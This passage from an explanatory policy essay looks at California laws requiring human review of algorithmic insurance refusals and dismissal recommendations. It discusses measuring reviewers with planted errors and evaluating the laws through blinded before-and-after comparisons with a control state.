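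A regulator could instead set a standard for results. It could require an insurer to plant known errors in its reviewers' queues and report how many the reviewers caught and how many correct recommendations they wrongly rejected. If reviewers caught 80 of 200 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 33% and 47%, which is precise enough to identify a very poor process. The regulator would have to choose or check the planted cases itself, since an insurer could easily use obvious ones.

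Such a standard would allow companies to try different methods, such as having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's recommendation. It would also expose reviewers who add nothing. But it would be expensive for a small employer that dismisses three people a year, and three decisions are too few to measure. Rules about evidence and procedure, like those in SB 947, are more practical for small organisations.

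### Has a human-review law changed outcomes?

There is little direct evidence on whether these rules work. No published study appears to have measured whether SB 1120 reduced wrongful refusals, and SB 947 hasn't taken effect yet. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were signing refusals in batches, so requiring a signature is not enough by itself. The requirement probably changed outcomes before then, but only by making small claims too expensive to refuse.

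To test SB 1120, independent doctors could re-examine random samples of refusals from before and after January 2025, both in California and in a state without such a law. If the share of refusals that were wrongful fell from 20% to 14% in California and from 20% to 17% in the other state, the law's estimated effect would be 3 percentage points instead of 6, because something else was also reducing errors. The doctors would have to judge the cases without knowing which state or year they came from.

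SB 947 offers a better opportunity because researchers can collect data before it takes effect. They have until July 2027 to record how often managers in California reject software's recommendation to dismiss someone, and how often they are right to do so.
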